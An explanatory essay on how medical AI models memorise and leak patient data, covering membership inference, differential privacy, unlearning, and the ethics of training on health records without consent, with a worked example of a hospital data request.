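Some researchers share synthetic scans instead of real ones, assuming that no real patient appears in them. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, using latent diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image. They trained the models on four collections of scans, then had each model generate as many scans as it had trained on, without asking for any particular patient.

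To find copies, the researchers used a second neural network that recognises a scan even if it has been rotated, flipped or given a different contrast. They matched each training scan with the most similar synthetic scan, and counted the synthetic scan as a copy if the two were more alike than 95 per cent of the closest matches between training scans and real scans held out of training. On average, the models had memorised 37.2 per cent of the training scans, and 68.7 per cent of the synthetic scans were copies.

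| Training data | Number of scans | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries (CT) | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knees (MRI) | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brains (MRI) | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The ranges cover two versions of the model. False matches explain only a small part of these figures. When applied to X-rays that were not in the training data, the same check wrongly classified about 6 per cent as memorised. Two radiologists reviewed 50 of the X-ray copies, and each rejected only six. Most of the rest differed from the original in small ways, such as a missing blood vessel. These results do not show that anyone could identify the patients without a named scan for comparison.

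The training sets were small, and commercial developers often have far more data. Doubling the number of X-rays from 10,000 to 20,000 lowered the risk for each patient, as the share memorised fell from 33 to 17.7 per cent, but the number of memorised images rose slightly, from about 3,300 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and rotating the images during training worked better for X-rays, cutting the share from 33 to 6 per cent, but hardly helped with the heart scans.

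### Names and dates from hospital notes

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, further trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale New Haven Health. They left the identifiers in to see what the model would retain. With this training, the model's first suggested diagnosis was correct in 54.8 per cent of test cases, up from 48.6 per cent.

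When the researchers gave the model part of each training record to continue, its 10,000 responses contained 3,192 identifying details from those records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The example they give of a name is a doctor's, so the count does not show how many patients the model named.

Removing identifiers before training would have prevented most of this, but probably not all. The researchers read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the training text. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family.

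Developers often stop training when a model no longer improves on held-out records. That did not prevent memorisation here, because word-for-word copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Tests on coded records

Models such as Foresight learn from codes instead of free text. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) devised six tests for such models and applied them to EHRMamba2, which they trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of American hospital records. In one test, they removed any codes for a sensitive condition from part of a patient's history, then had the model generate many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if more than 30 per cent of the continuations included the condition.

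The model flagged nobody when given only a patient's age, but when given the first 50 codes it flagged 202 patients for mental illness, 162 for substance abuse and 23 for infectious disease. Between 41 and 72 per cent of those flagged had the condition, but the model missed nearly 90 per cent or more of the patients who had it.

A model can correctly predict a patient's diagnosis without having memorised their record. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, but many doctors would consider HIV on the same evidence. The researchers were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of continuations. This is still weak evidence of memorisation, because heavy drinkers fall more often. To check such cases, the researchers changed the patient's age. If a small change made the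 prediction disappear, the model had probably memorised that patient's record. In the two examples they describe in detail, however, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages.

The researchers also looked at patients whose records are easier to trace. Prompts using diagnoses that occurred only once in the data produced two worrying results, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, but both diagnosis codes suggest a sensitive condition by themselves. The researchers recommended extra caution with patients over 85, who made up about 5 per cent of the data, because a leaked record would be easier to link to a person.

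Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memorisation from medical knowledge more cleanly by adding a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. Nothing in a medical history predicts the label, so a model can beat chance only if it has memorised something about the patient. A model trained on 228,508 patients scored 0.549 for those patients and 0.500, or chance, for patients held out of training. When the researchers deliberately overtrained the same design on only 1,000 patients, it scored 1.000. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, and the normally trained model showed very little.

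The model did not reveal training patients' depression either. Given a short stretch of history unique to one patient, it generated the diagnosis in 16.4 per cent of continuations for training patients with depression and 16.8 per cent for held-out ones. This is the best evidence so far that a large model of coded records can be fairly safe, although the researchers note that other attacks might reveal more.

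The number of parameters per patient may explain part of the difference. The normally trained model had about 217 parameters for each patient, and the overtrained one had 49,500. By the same crude measure, Foresight has about four.

Developers of synthetic patient records run privacy tests, but the results are hard to compare. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) reviewed four prominent generators, whose developers had all tested for membership inference in different ways. One test ignored the order of events in a patient's history, and another assumed that the half of the records closest to the synthetic ones were the training records. The paper recommends that developers also test individual patients. In its experiment, a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients reproduced parts of their records almost perfectly when given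 enough of the preceding history. This shows that such an audit works, but it doesn't measure how often real generators leak patient data.

### How membership can reveal a diagnosis

Membership inference is possible because models often make slightly more confident predictions on records they trained on. Someone attempting it usually needs at least part of the target's record already, and learns only whether the model trained on that record.

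Finding out that someone's records were used to train a model amounts to a diagnosis if the model was trained at a cancer clinic, but reveals almost nothing if it was trained on the general population. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. An employer who had someone's blood test results and discovered that the model had trained on them would learn that the person had cancer.

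A membership test can miss most patients and still be informative about those it flags. Suppose someone checks 10,000 people, 1 per cent of whom were in the training set. The test catches 10 per cent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

- Members flagged: 100 × 10% = 10
- Others flagged: 9,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10

The test flags 20 people, about half of whom were in the training set, compared with one in 100 of everyone checked. It misses the other 90 people who were in the training set. If the tester could first narrow the list to people with an even chance of being in the training set, for example by knowing which hospital they attended, about 99 per cent of those flagged would be in it.

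Experiments on medical models have mostly found little average leakage of patient data. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference between training and held-out patients. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Yun, 2025) reported "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers questions about patients' records.

### The patients most exposed

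Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient separately. For each of seven data sets of medical images, heart tracings and emergency records, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that every record was used to train some models but not others. They could then calculate how reliably a membership test would distinguish models trained on a given record from models trained without it.

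Averaged over all patients, the test did little better than guessing. In every data set, however, it was almost always right about a small number of patients, which the researchers defined as a score of at least 0.95. This number grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, the smallest model exposed no one in this way. The largest exposed about one in ten patients, though it was also much better at diagnosis. The skin data did not show which images belonged to the same person, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient.

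Patients from small groups in the training data, including some with the most to lose from disclosure, were often over-represented among those easiest to detect. In the emergency records, the most vulnerable 1 per cent included 31 per cent more records from Black patients than their share of the data would predict, 126 per cent more from patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 18 per cent more from patients with cancer. Among the most vulnerable mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected.

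These results make average scores less reassuring, including the 0.549 that Stibbe and colleagues reported. They do not contradict that score, because Knolle and colleagues studied diagnostic models, and nobody has yet done the same patient-by-patient calculation for a model like Foresight. Doing so would mean training 200 versions of a large generative model, which would be very expensive.

### What the user knows and what the model reveals

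In their August 2026 framework, Tonekaboni and colleagues grade a leak on two scales. One is how much the user must already know about a particular patient to trigger or confirm it. The other is what the model reveals, from details that someone could link to a patient with outside information up to details that identify the patient directly. A leak is most serious when the user needs to know nothing and the model gives a name. They illustrate the scales with invented cases, including these:

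| Model | What the user knows | What the model reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Public generator of brain scans | Nothing about any patient | A near-copy of a real scan, without a name |
| Public tool for writing clinical notes | A hospital, a month and some symptoms | Text close to a real patient's note |
| Hospital tool that completes discharge notes | The current patient needs a cardiology appointment | Another patient's name |
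| Public model for reading breast tissue slides | A slide from a known patient | That the patient was in a breast cancer training set |

The framework is useful because it links test results to decisions. If anyone can trigger a leak without knowing anything about the patient, the developer should test more widely and restrict access. If the leak requires a full hospital chart, it matters less, because whoever has the chart already knows most of what the model could reveal. But the framework sets no threshold at which a developer must act, and its grades are judgements that can be disputed. For example, the researchers class the note-writing case as needing no patient-specific knowledge, although the prompt matches clues that the patient had posted online.

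The framework from Tonekaboni and colleagues also supports the view that the practical risk is low in controlled settings. They point out that ordinary data breaches are often an easier way to get patients' information than querying a model. A hospital can also limit who uses a model and log what they ask, and outsiders cannot reach a model that stays in a secure environment, as Foresight does. These controls work much better against snooping than against accidents such as the discharge-note case, in which an authorised doctor accepts a suggestion during normal work and puts one patient's name in another's file.

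### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Models memorise repeated material more readily, so developers often delete duplicates before training. However, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that standard methods leave near-duplicates in place, and that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Hospital records contain many near-duplicates, because doctors copy earlier notes into new ones and patients return for similar scans. Deleting all of them would also remove much of the information about how an illness changes.

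An output filter checks a model's answers and blocks those that seem to contain personal details. It can stop a known leak quickly, but the information stays in the parameters, and a user who keeps rephrasing a request may get around the filter. The filter also has to recognise what is sensitive, and the software that Li and colleagues used missed some identifiers. If a developer publishes the model itself, users can run it without the filter.

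### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to each update. The result must be almost as likely whether or not a given record was in the data. Formally, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

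The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

The guarantee limits how accurate any membership test can be. Leaving δ aside, the share of members a test catches can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The test in the earlier example caught 10 per cent of members and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of non-members, a ratio of 100, which is impossible if ε is below about 4.6. With ε = 1, a test that caught 10 per cent of members would have to flag at least 3.7 per cent of everyone else. Among the 10,000 people, it would flag 10 members and at least 364 others, so fewer than 3 per cent of those flagged would be members. With ε = 10, the ratio can be as high as about 22,000, so the guarantee alone would not rule out a very accurate test, although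 real attacks usually do much worse than the limit.

Stronger protection reduces accuracy. According to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, performance often falls sharply or training fails near ε = 1, while well-prepared models can remain clinically acceptable near ε = 10. The loss depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), the diagnostic score of a model pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, fell from 0.89 without protection to 0.77 at ε = 8.6 and about 0.75 at ε = 1. The score of a model pretrained on the medical collection MIMIC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 at ε = 8.2 and 0.84 at ε = 0.7. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found the same advantage for medical pretraining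 on five sets of chest X-rays.

Differential privacy protects only the records used in the training stage that applies it. If a model was pretrained on patients' images, those patients get no guarantee unless the developer also applied differential privacy during pretraining.

The usual guarantee also applies to each record rather than each patient, so a patient with five scans in the data is protected only about as well as if the privacy budget were five times as large. Knolle and colleagues found that membership tests became less successful as protection increased, but at ε = 1 the tests still did better on some patients than the limit for a single record would allow. The researchers recommend calculating the guarantee for each patient. They are optimistic that developers can achieve strong protection with little loss of accuracy, but expect a trade-off for rare diseases, where a model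 may have to learn from a few unusual patients to do well.

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* treats the choice of privacy budget (ε) as a matter of policy, since researchers can calculate the privacy risk and the loss of accuracy but not how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. A hospital might reasonably accept a larger ε for a model that only its own doctors use than for one it publishes.

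### Unlearning and retraining

If a patient withdraws, or a test finds a leak, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without that patient's record, though the new model may memorise other people's records. Retraining is affordable for a model of Foresight's size, but much less affordable for a very large one.

Unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records, and is meant to be cheaper than retraining from scratch. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend it only "where feasible", along with targeted retraining, to fix a known leak. Training the model further on other data is not enough to remove what it has memorised. Li and colleagues tested a medical language model before and after further training on exam questions. The memorised passages they found came from clinical guidelines, and with the longest prompts, 87 per cent of those found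 in either version appeared in both.

It is also hard to prove that unlearning has worked. A developer can run a membership test on the withdrawn record, but a negative result may mean only that the test was too weak. Neither unlearning nor retraining changes copies of the old model that other hospitals or companies have already downloaded.

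## What should justify access without individual consent

A developer may train a model that reveals nothing about any patient but still use records that some patients would have refused to share. Ethicists disagree about whether this wrongs those patients if the risk to each is tiny. Some hold that patients have a duty to share their records for medical research, while others hold that only the patient may decide. The argument for going ahead without consent is strongest when a hospital studies de-identified records to improve its own care. It is weaker when a company sells the result, because any benefit to patients then depends on the company's prices and promises.

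### Respect for the patient's control

People give different weight to privacy, medical progress and the interests of groups they belong to. Nobody else knows how a particular patient balances these things, so an ethics committee cannot choose on that patient's behalf. Ploug (2020) bases his defence of consent on this argument in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*. He also makes a practical argument about trust, citing studies in which 12 to 15 per cent of patients withheld information from health staff because they worried about privacy. Withholding information can make patients' treatment worse and their records less useful to researchers.

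Critics reply that not every choice matters enough to need consent. Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* that respecting autonomy mainly means letting people shape the basic course of their lives. Whether software learns from someone's de-identified chest scan rarely affects that course.

Ploug's best answer is that research can harm people without identifying anyone. He cites a study that found people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health service about €1,400 a year more than average, a result that could add to prejudice against them. But individual consent gives little protection against such harm. If one obese patient refuses, the result stays the same, just as one Havasupai participant's withdrawal would not have changed the research on the tribe. Ploug says that informed patients can also protest publicly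 and persuade others to withdraw, but to do that they mainly need to know about the research.

### The duty of easy rescue

The philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes are a trivial cost compared with a life. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply the same reasoning to patient records:

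1. If a small cost to one person brings a large benefit to another, that person ought to accept the cost.
2. The same is true of a group if each member's cost is small and the combined benefit is large.
3. Research on records can bring large benefits, and it costs each patient only a small added risk of a privacy breach.
4. Patients therefore ought to contribute their records.

Some conclude that researchers need not ask for consent when the risk is minimal, because societies already impose small burdens, such as taxes and jury service, without asking each person.

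To show that the risk is minimal, they estimate that breaches at American health care providers exposed about 0.02 per cent of people's records a year, while road accidents injured about 0.7 per cent of people. They call the estimate very rough. It excludes contractors, which caused most of the breaches, because they say these firms do not do health research. But an AI company that holds a copy of the records may be more like those contractors than like a university. With contractors included, the figures give about 1.07 million records exposed a year, or 0.33 per cent of the population, which is still below the road injury rate but about 16 times their estimate.

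Ploug objects that this is not a duty of rescue, because rescue means preventing harm and much research prevents none. A passer-by must save a drowning child but need not buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if the toy is cheap and the child would love it. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* sets out similarly strict conditions, including that the situation resembles an accident and that nobody else is better able to help.

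Porsdam Mann and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that signing an organ donor card may not save anyone either, yet it is reasonable to expect people to sign because the burden is small. This is a fair reply about uncertainty, but it does not address price. Ploug gives the example of a company with a monopoly on HIV drugs in South Africa, which could earn most by charging a price only the richest tenth could afford. If a company prices a diagnostic program in the same way, the people whose records trained it may not be among those it rescues.

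Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who support this argument, would still ask for consent for riskier research, such as studies of rare diseases. They would make an exception only if asking is impracticable, the benefit far outweighs the risk, the public knows about the research and people are compensated for any harm. The records of patients with rare diseases are often the most useful for training a model, and the experiments on trained models suggest that these patients may also be among the most exposed.

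### The learning health system

In a learning health system, doctors continually use what they learn from routine care to improve later care. Faden and colleagues argue that everyone has an interest in care that is good, fair and affordable, and that such care requires information about nearly everyone. They argue that patients owe a proportionate contribution because they already benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. Paying taxes or hospital bills does not fulfill this duty, because money cannot replace the missing information.

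Patients' duty covers reviews of de-identified records if the work is reasonably likely to improve care and the data are secure. It does not cover trials of experimental devices, which still need consent. The duty is one of seven obligations in the framework. Others require hospitals to respect patients' rights, avoid imposing non-clinical risks and reduce unjust inequalities. Respecting patients' rights includes telling them what research is under way. In a later work quoted in *Genomic testing in healthcare*, Kass and Faden add that hospitals must put what they learn into practice.

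A company that uses the records to build a product and sells it elsewhere breaks this exchange, because the patients have contributed but their own hospital may never improve. Defenders of the framework could reply that it classifies a project by its aim, regardless of who carries it out, and that a contract can oblige the company to share what it learns with the hospital. That would work for patients who keep using the hospital but do little for people who cannot afford its care, so their duty to give something back is hard to justify.

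### Clinical data as a public good

David Larson and colleagues at Stanford argue in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a scan has served its original purpose once the patient has received care, and that hospitals should then treat it as a public good, to be used for future patients. In their view, nobody owns the data for secondary uses, so neither the patient nor the hospital has an owner's right to withhold or sell them.

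*Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020), a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a framework in which hospitals would share de-identified data with developers who identify themselves and accept the duties of a steward. Hospitals would not sell the data, least of all under an exclusive deal, but companies could profit from their own work on it. Hospitals would not need patients' consent, and patients would not necessarily be able to opt out.

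The step from "nobody owns the data" to "others may use them" is weak, because a doctor must keep a patient's secret even though nobody owns the secret. Larson and colleagues would answer that de-identification removes the problem, because researchers look "through" the data at a disease and not "at" the patient. Megan Doerr of the research organisation Sage Bionetworks supports wide sharing but doubts that de-identification is enough. *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (Borfitz, 2020) quotes her as saying that scientists "can't promise anybody that their privacy is going to be protected". She wants the law to provide compensation when someone misuses the data.

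The premise about purpose is also doubtful for scans, because radiologists often compare a new scan with an old one. Doerr expects some hospitals to claim lasting ownership, arguing that records remain useful for a patient's whole life.

### care.data and social licence

In 2013 and 2014, NHS England prepared to collect patients' records from GP practices every month under a scheme called care.data. A 2012 Act gave NHS England the legal power to do this, and patients could opt out. *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation* reports that the leaflets sent to 26.5 million households did not name care.data. NHS England suspended the scheme in February 2014, within weeks of its launch, after patients and doctors objected.

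Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, conclude that care.data was lawful but lacked a social licence, meaning public acceptance that goes beyond legal permission. The scheme's leaflet described the benefits but not the risks, and contained no opt-out form. The scheme also changed what patients expected of their GPs, and one of its declared aims was economic growth. Carter and colleagues argue that a social licence depends on reciprocity, non-exploitation and service of the public good.

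A popular policy is not necessarily right. The public might reject a harmless study, or accept an unfair one after a clever campaign. Carter and colleagues try to avoid this problem by separating real dialogue from public relations, and by asking only that reasonable citizens could see a decision as defensible. *Giving something back*, a review of British and Irish attitudes, lends them some support because it found that people's views on sharing health data largely follow established ethical principles.

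Nobody can measure a social licence in advance. Carter and colleagues explained the failure of care.data after it had happened, but their account also fit the next attempt to collect GP records, which the government shelved in 2021 after mass opt-outs.

### How asking for consent biases the data

A study limited to patients who consent may give wrong answers about all patients if those who consent differ from those who do not, a problem called consent bias. *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* (Zondag, Groenhof and colleagues, 2023) measured the differences among 5,730 patients whom a hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands, had asked for consent. Of these, 41.5 per cent agreed, 33.3 per cent refused and 25.2 per cent never answered. The researchers could compare all three groups only because an ethics committee let them use the records of people who had not agreed.

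People aged 70 or over made up 33 per cent of those who agreed but about 43 per cent of everyone invited. Those who refused were also less educated and more likely to have had cardiovascular disease. However, the hospital asked to store blood as well as to use records, so more people might have agreed to the use of records alone.

Consent rates vary widely. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review of 15 studies, found that an average of 84 per cent agreed when researchers asked for consent. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8 per cent stayed in. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an earlier review that put agreement at about half. They also report that registrations at the Hamburg cancer registry fell by 70 per cent after a consent rule came in, and research on the registry stopped.

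Missing patients do not always distort the results. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have lung cancer, and 60 per cent of them agree to share their scans, compared with 80 per cent of other patients. The cancer rate in the data is then:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 79.2) ≈ 0.75 per cent

If a quarter of lung cancer patients were missing from the data, a study of how common the disease is would undercount it by a quarter. A program that finds tumours on scans might be unaffected, as long as the missing patients' tumours look like everyone else's. It would do worse if those patients were mostly frail people whose scans look different.

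Statisticians have disagreed about how large this bias usually is. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that one team, using a hypothetical study, calculated a small bias that researchers could largely correct. A second team changed the assumptions and found that the bias could be very large. Ploug concludes that the mere possibility of bias is a weak reason to drop consent. He is right that a developer should have to show why bias matters for its own project. For instance, bias among UK Biobank's volunteers seems to have done little harm to Delphi-2M's predictions for Danes.

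### What patients accept

*Children and young people broadly support health data research* (NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Oxford Health, November 2026) describes a review of studies covering more than 4,700 young people and almost 1,500 parents and carers. They generally supported research on large health data sets if it had a clear benefit, safeguards and a trustworthy organisation running it. The review covered health research in general and did not test support for companies that train AI.

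In Scotland, the polling company Ipsos ran a survey and workshops on research that uses doctors' free-text notes. Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, report broad support for this research, provided it has strong safeguards, human oversight and a demonstrable public benefit. The organisers first explained how doctors write such notes and how software removes identifiers. The results therefore reflect informed opinion, which may differ from the first reaction of a patient who reads about a data deal in the news.

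Online discussions suggest that people worry more about how doctors use AI than about its training data. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 posts about such concerns from 14 medical communities on Reddit. About 32 per cent were mainly about human oversight and 30 per cent about safety, while at most 0.5 per cent were about sharing data with third parties. But this is not a survey, and people who don't know that data has been shared cannot complain about it.

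In the survey that Australia's Information Commissioner cited, most people wanted companies to ask before training AI on their data. But people who want to be asked won't necessarily refuse. Most participants in the American study of ageing agreed when researchers went back to them.

### A request for two million CT scans

Suppose a company asks five public hospitals in an EU country for two million CT scans and the radiologists' reports. It wants to train a program that detects lung tumours and other abnormalities, then sell it. Some of the scans are ten years old, and nobody has asked the patients for consent. Larson and colleagues would probably approve if the hospitals de-identified the scans and offered them to other developers too. Ploug would object unless patients had a choice. Under the other positions, whether the company should get the scans depends on the terms.

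**Necessity.** The argument from easy rescue applies only if the project is valuable and could not use existing data instead. The company could train on 100,000 scans, then 200,000, and see how much the program improves. This would take time, but if accuracy levels off, the company does not need the rest. Rare conditions are the best reason for the full request, because a condition that appears on one scan in 10,000 would appear about 10 times in 100,000 scans and 200 times in two million. Larson and colleagues would require less, since they would share data with any developer who accepts the duties of a steward.

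**Data minimisation.** Easy rescue and respect for control are both reasons to send as little data as possible. The main difficulty is the reports, because they contain names. Casey and colleagues found between about 1,700 and 12,900 names per 2,000 X-ray reports at three Scottish research centres, though the highest figure was estimated from a smaller sample. Many were doctors' names. At those rates, two million reports would contain 1.7 to 12.9 million names, and software that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 17,000 to 129,000.

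The hospitals could instead give the company a short list of findings from each report, such as "nodule, 8 mm, right lung", and keep the text themselves. This would take staff time, and the company might object because it would lose details that could improve the program. If an image still shows a name, for example on a necklace in a CT scan, Larson and colleagues would require the company to report it and discard the data as directed.

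**Lawful basis.** Carter and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum, and none of the ethical arguments can replace it. The special-category condition would probably be the hardest for the company to meet. If the national research law does not cover commercial development, the company may have to find a public partner or wait for a European permit. Ploug would still consider the project unjustified without consent, even if it were lawful.

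**Independent review.** Faden and colleagues want someone to assess a project's effect on patients' rights and on inequality. *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* notes that several countries, including the UK and the Netherlands, allow limited or no ethics review for de-identified data, although such research can still affect groups. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would exempt low-risk projects from lengthy review because delays can lead to deaths. This request is not clearly low-risk, since two million scans will include patients with very rare diseases. One review for all five hospitals would cost less than five separate ones.

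**Notice.** Faden and colleagues, Carter and colleagues and Doerr all want patients to know about such projects. If the scans came from a million people, letters at €1 each would cost the company €1 million, though messages through patient apps would be cheaper. Notices in clinics would miss people who no longer attend. In light of care.data, the notice should at least name the company, describe the risks and include a way to refuse.

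Respect for control and social licence both support an opt-out. Larson and colleagues would not guarantee one, and Doerr fears that opt-outs would make biased data worse. If 3 to 5 per cent of patients opted out, in line with the opt-out study and England's national figures, the company would lose roughly 60,000 to 100,000 scans, a small loss for giving people a choice. With individual notice, an opt-out might even satisfy Ploug, who defines consent broadly as an informed and free choice and leaves open which procedure to use. The opt-out has to come before training to have any effect on the model.

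### Where to train the model

Porsdam Mann and colleagues prefer systems that leave records where they are, because hackers who steal a central copy get everyone's records at once. Federated training is one such system. In its simplest form, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records. A central server then averages the copies' parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends the result back for another round of training.

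Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. Their models used coded events to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The simplest federated model scored 0.011 to 0.024 lower than a model trained on all the records together, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A more elaborate way of combining the copies did far worse, scoring 0.132 to 0.168 lower.

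The federated model was no better than models trained on each system's own full data. It helped mainly where local data were scarce, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. The hospitals should therefore ask whether the company needs data from all five of them. The result might differ for CT scans, particularly for rare conditions that no single hospital sees often.

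Almost all the improvement came within five to ten rounds. Ten rounds at five hospitals would mean 50 uploads, few enough for staff to check each one. A model that reads images might need more. The researchers had all the records available for comparison, so they did not face every difficulty of working across separate hospitals.

Each hospital would need powerful computers and data in a shared format. Sage Bionetworks faced these requirements when it ran a competition on hundreds of thousands of mammograms that it thought it could not de-identify. Developers sent in their models, and staff ran them on the images. According to Borfitz, grants paid for the project, and staff spent long hours making the data sets consistent by hand. *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* proposes a permanent version, a public utility that would give researchers access to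 screening scans stored at the clinics.

The company might prefer its own copy of the scans so that its engineers could look at the ones the program gets wrong. A secure data environment would let them do this without the scans leaving it. Neither arrangement gives patients a choice, and the finished model would still need to be tested for leaks of patient data before release.

### Reuse, audit and return of benefit

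**Limits on reuse.** Carter and colleagues' condition of non-exploitation suggests that the company should use the scans only for the program it described. The contract should also limit reuse of the model, since a program built to find tumours could be adapted to price insurance. The company would have to apply again for each new product, which it would probably resist if it hoped to build one general model for many uses. Larson and colleagues agree with banning re-identification, but they want hospitals to let other developers use the same scans. Sharing the scans is compatible with limiting their use if every developer applies separately.

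Larson would make whoever releases the data responsible for checking that the recipient keeps to the contract. Five hospitals may lack the staff to inspect a technology company. Doerr also asks who would punish a developer that isn't affiliated with a university. The hospitals could require the company to pay for an outside auditor and for insurance that compensates patients. Larson thinks whoever benefits from shared data should pay the costs of sharing it, but smaller developers might not be able to afford them. Doerr worries that scientists with little money couldn't either.

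**Return of benefit.** Faden and colleagues' argument depends on patients getting something back, and Carter and colleagues make reciprocity a condition of public acceptance. People disagree most about money. Larson accepts a reasonable access fee but not selling the records. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* would allow a standard national price if the profits went into health technology. Charging for access could pay for better care, but it would also give hospitals an incentive to approve weak projects, and a share of the company's sales would strengthen that incentive.

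The company could instead let the five hospitals use the program for free and publish how well it works for different groups of patients. In the United States, free use might count as payment for the records, as the Chicago case showed. Free use would also be worth little to patients if it led the hospitals to keep using the program after a better one came along.
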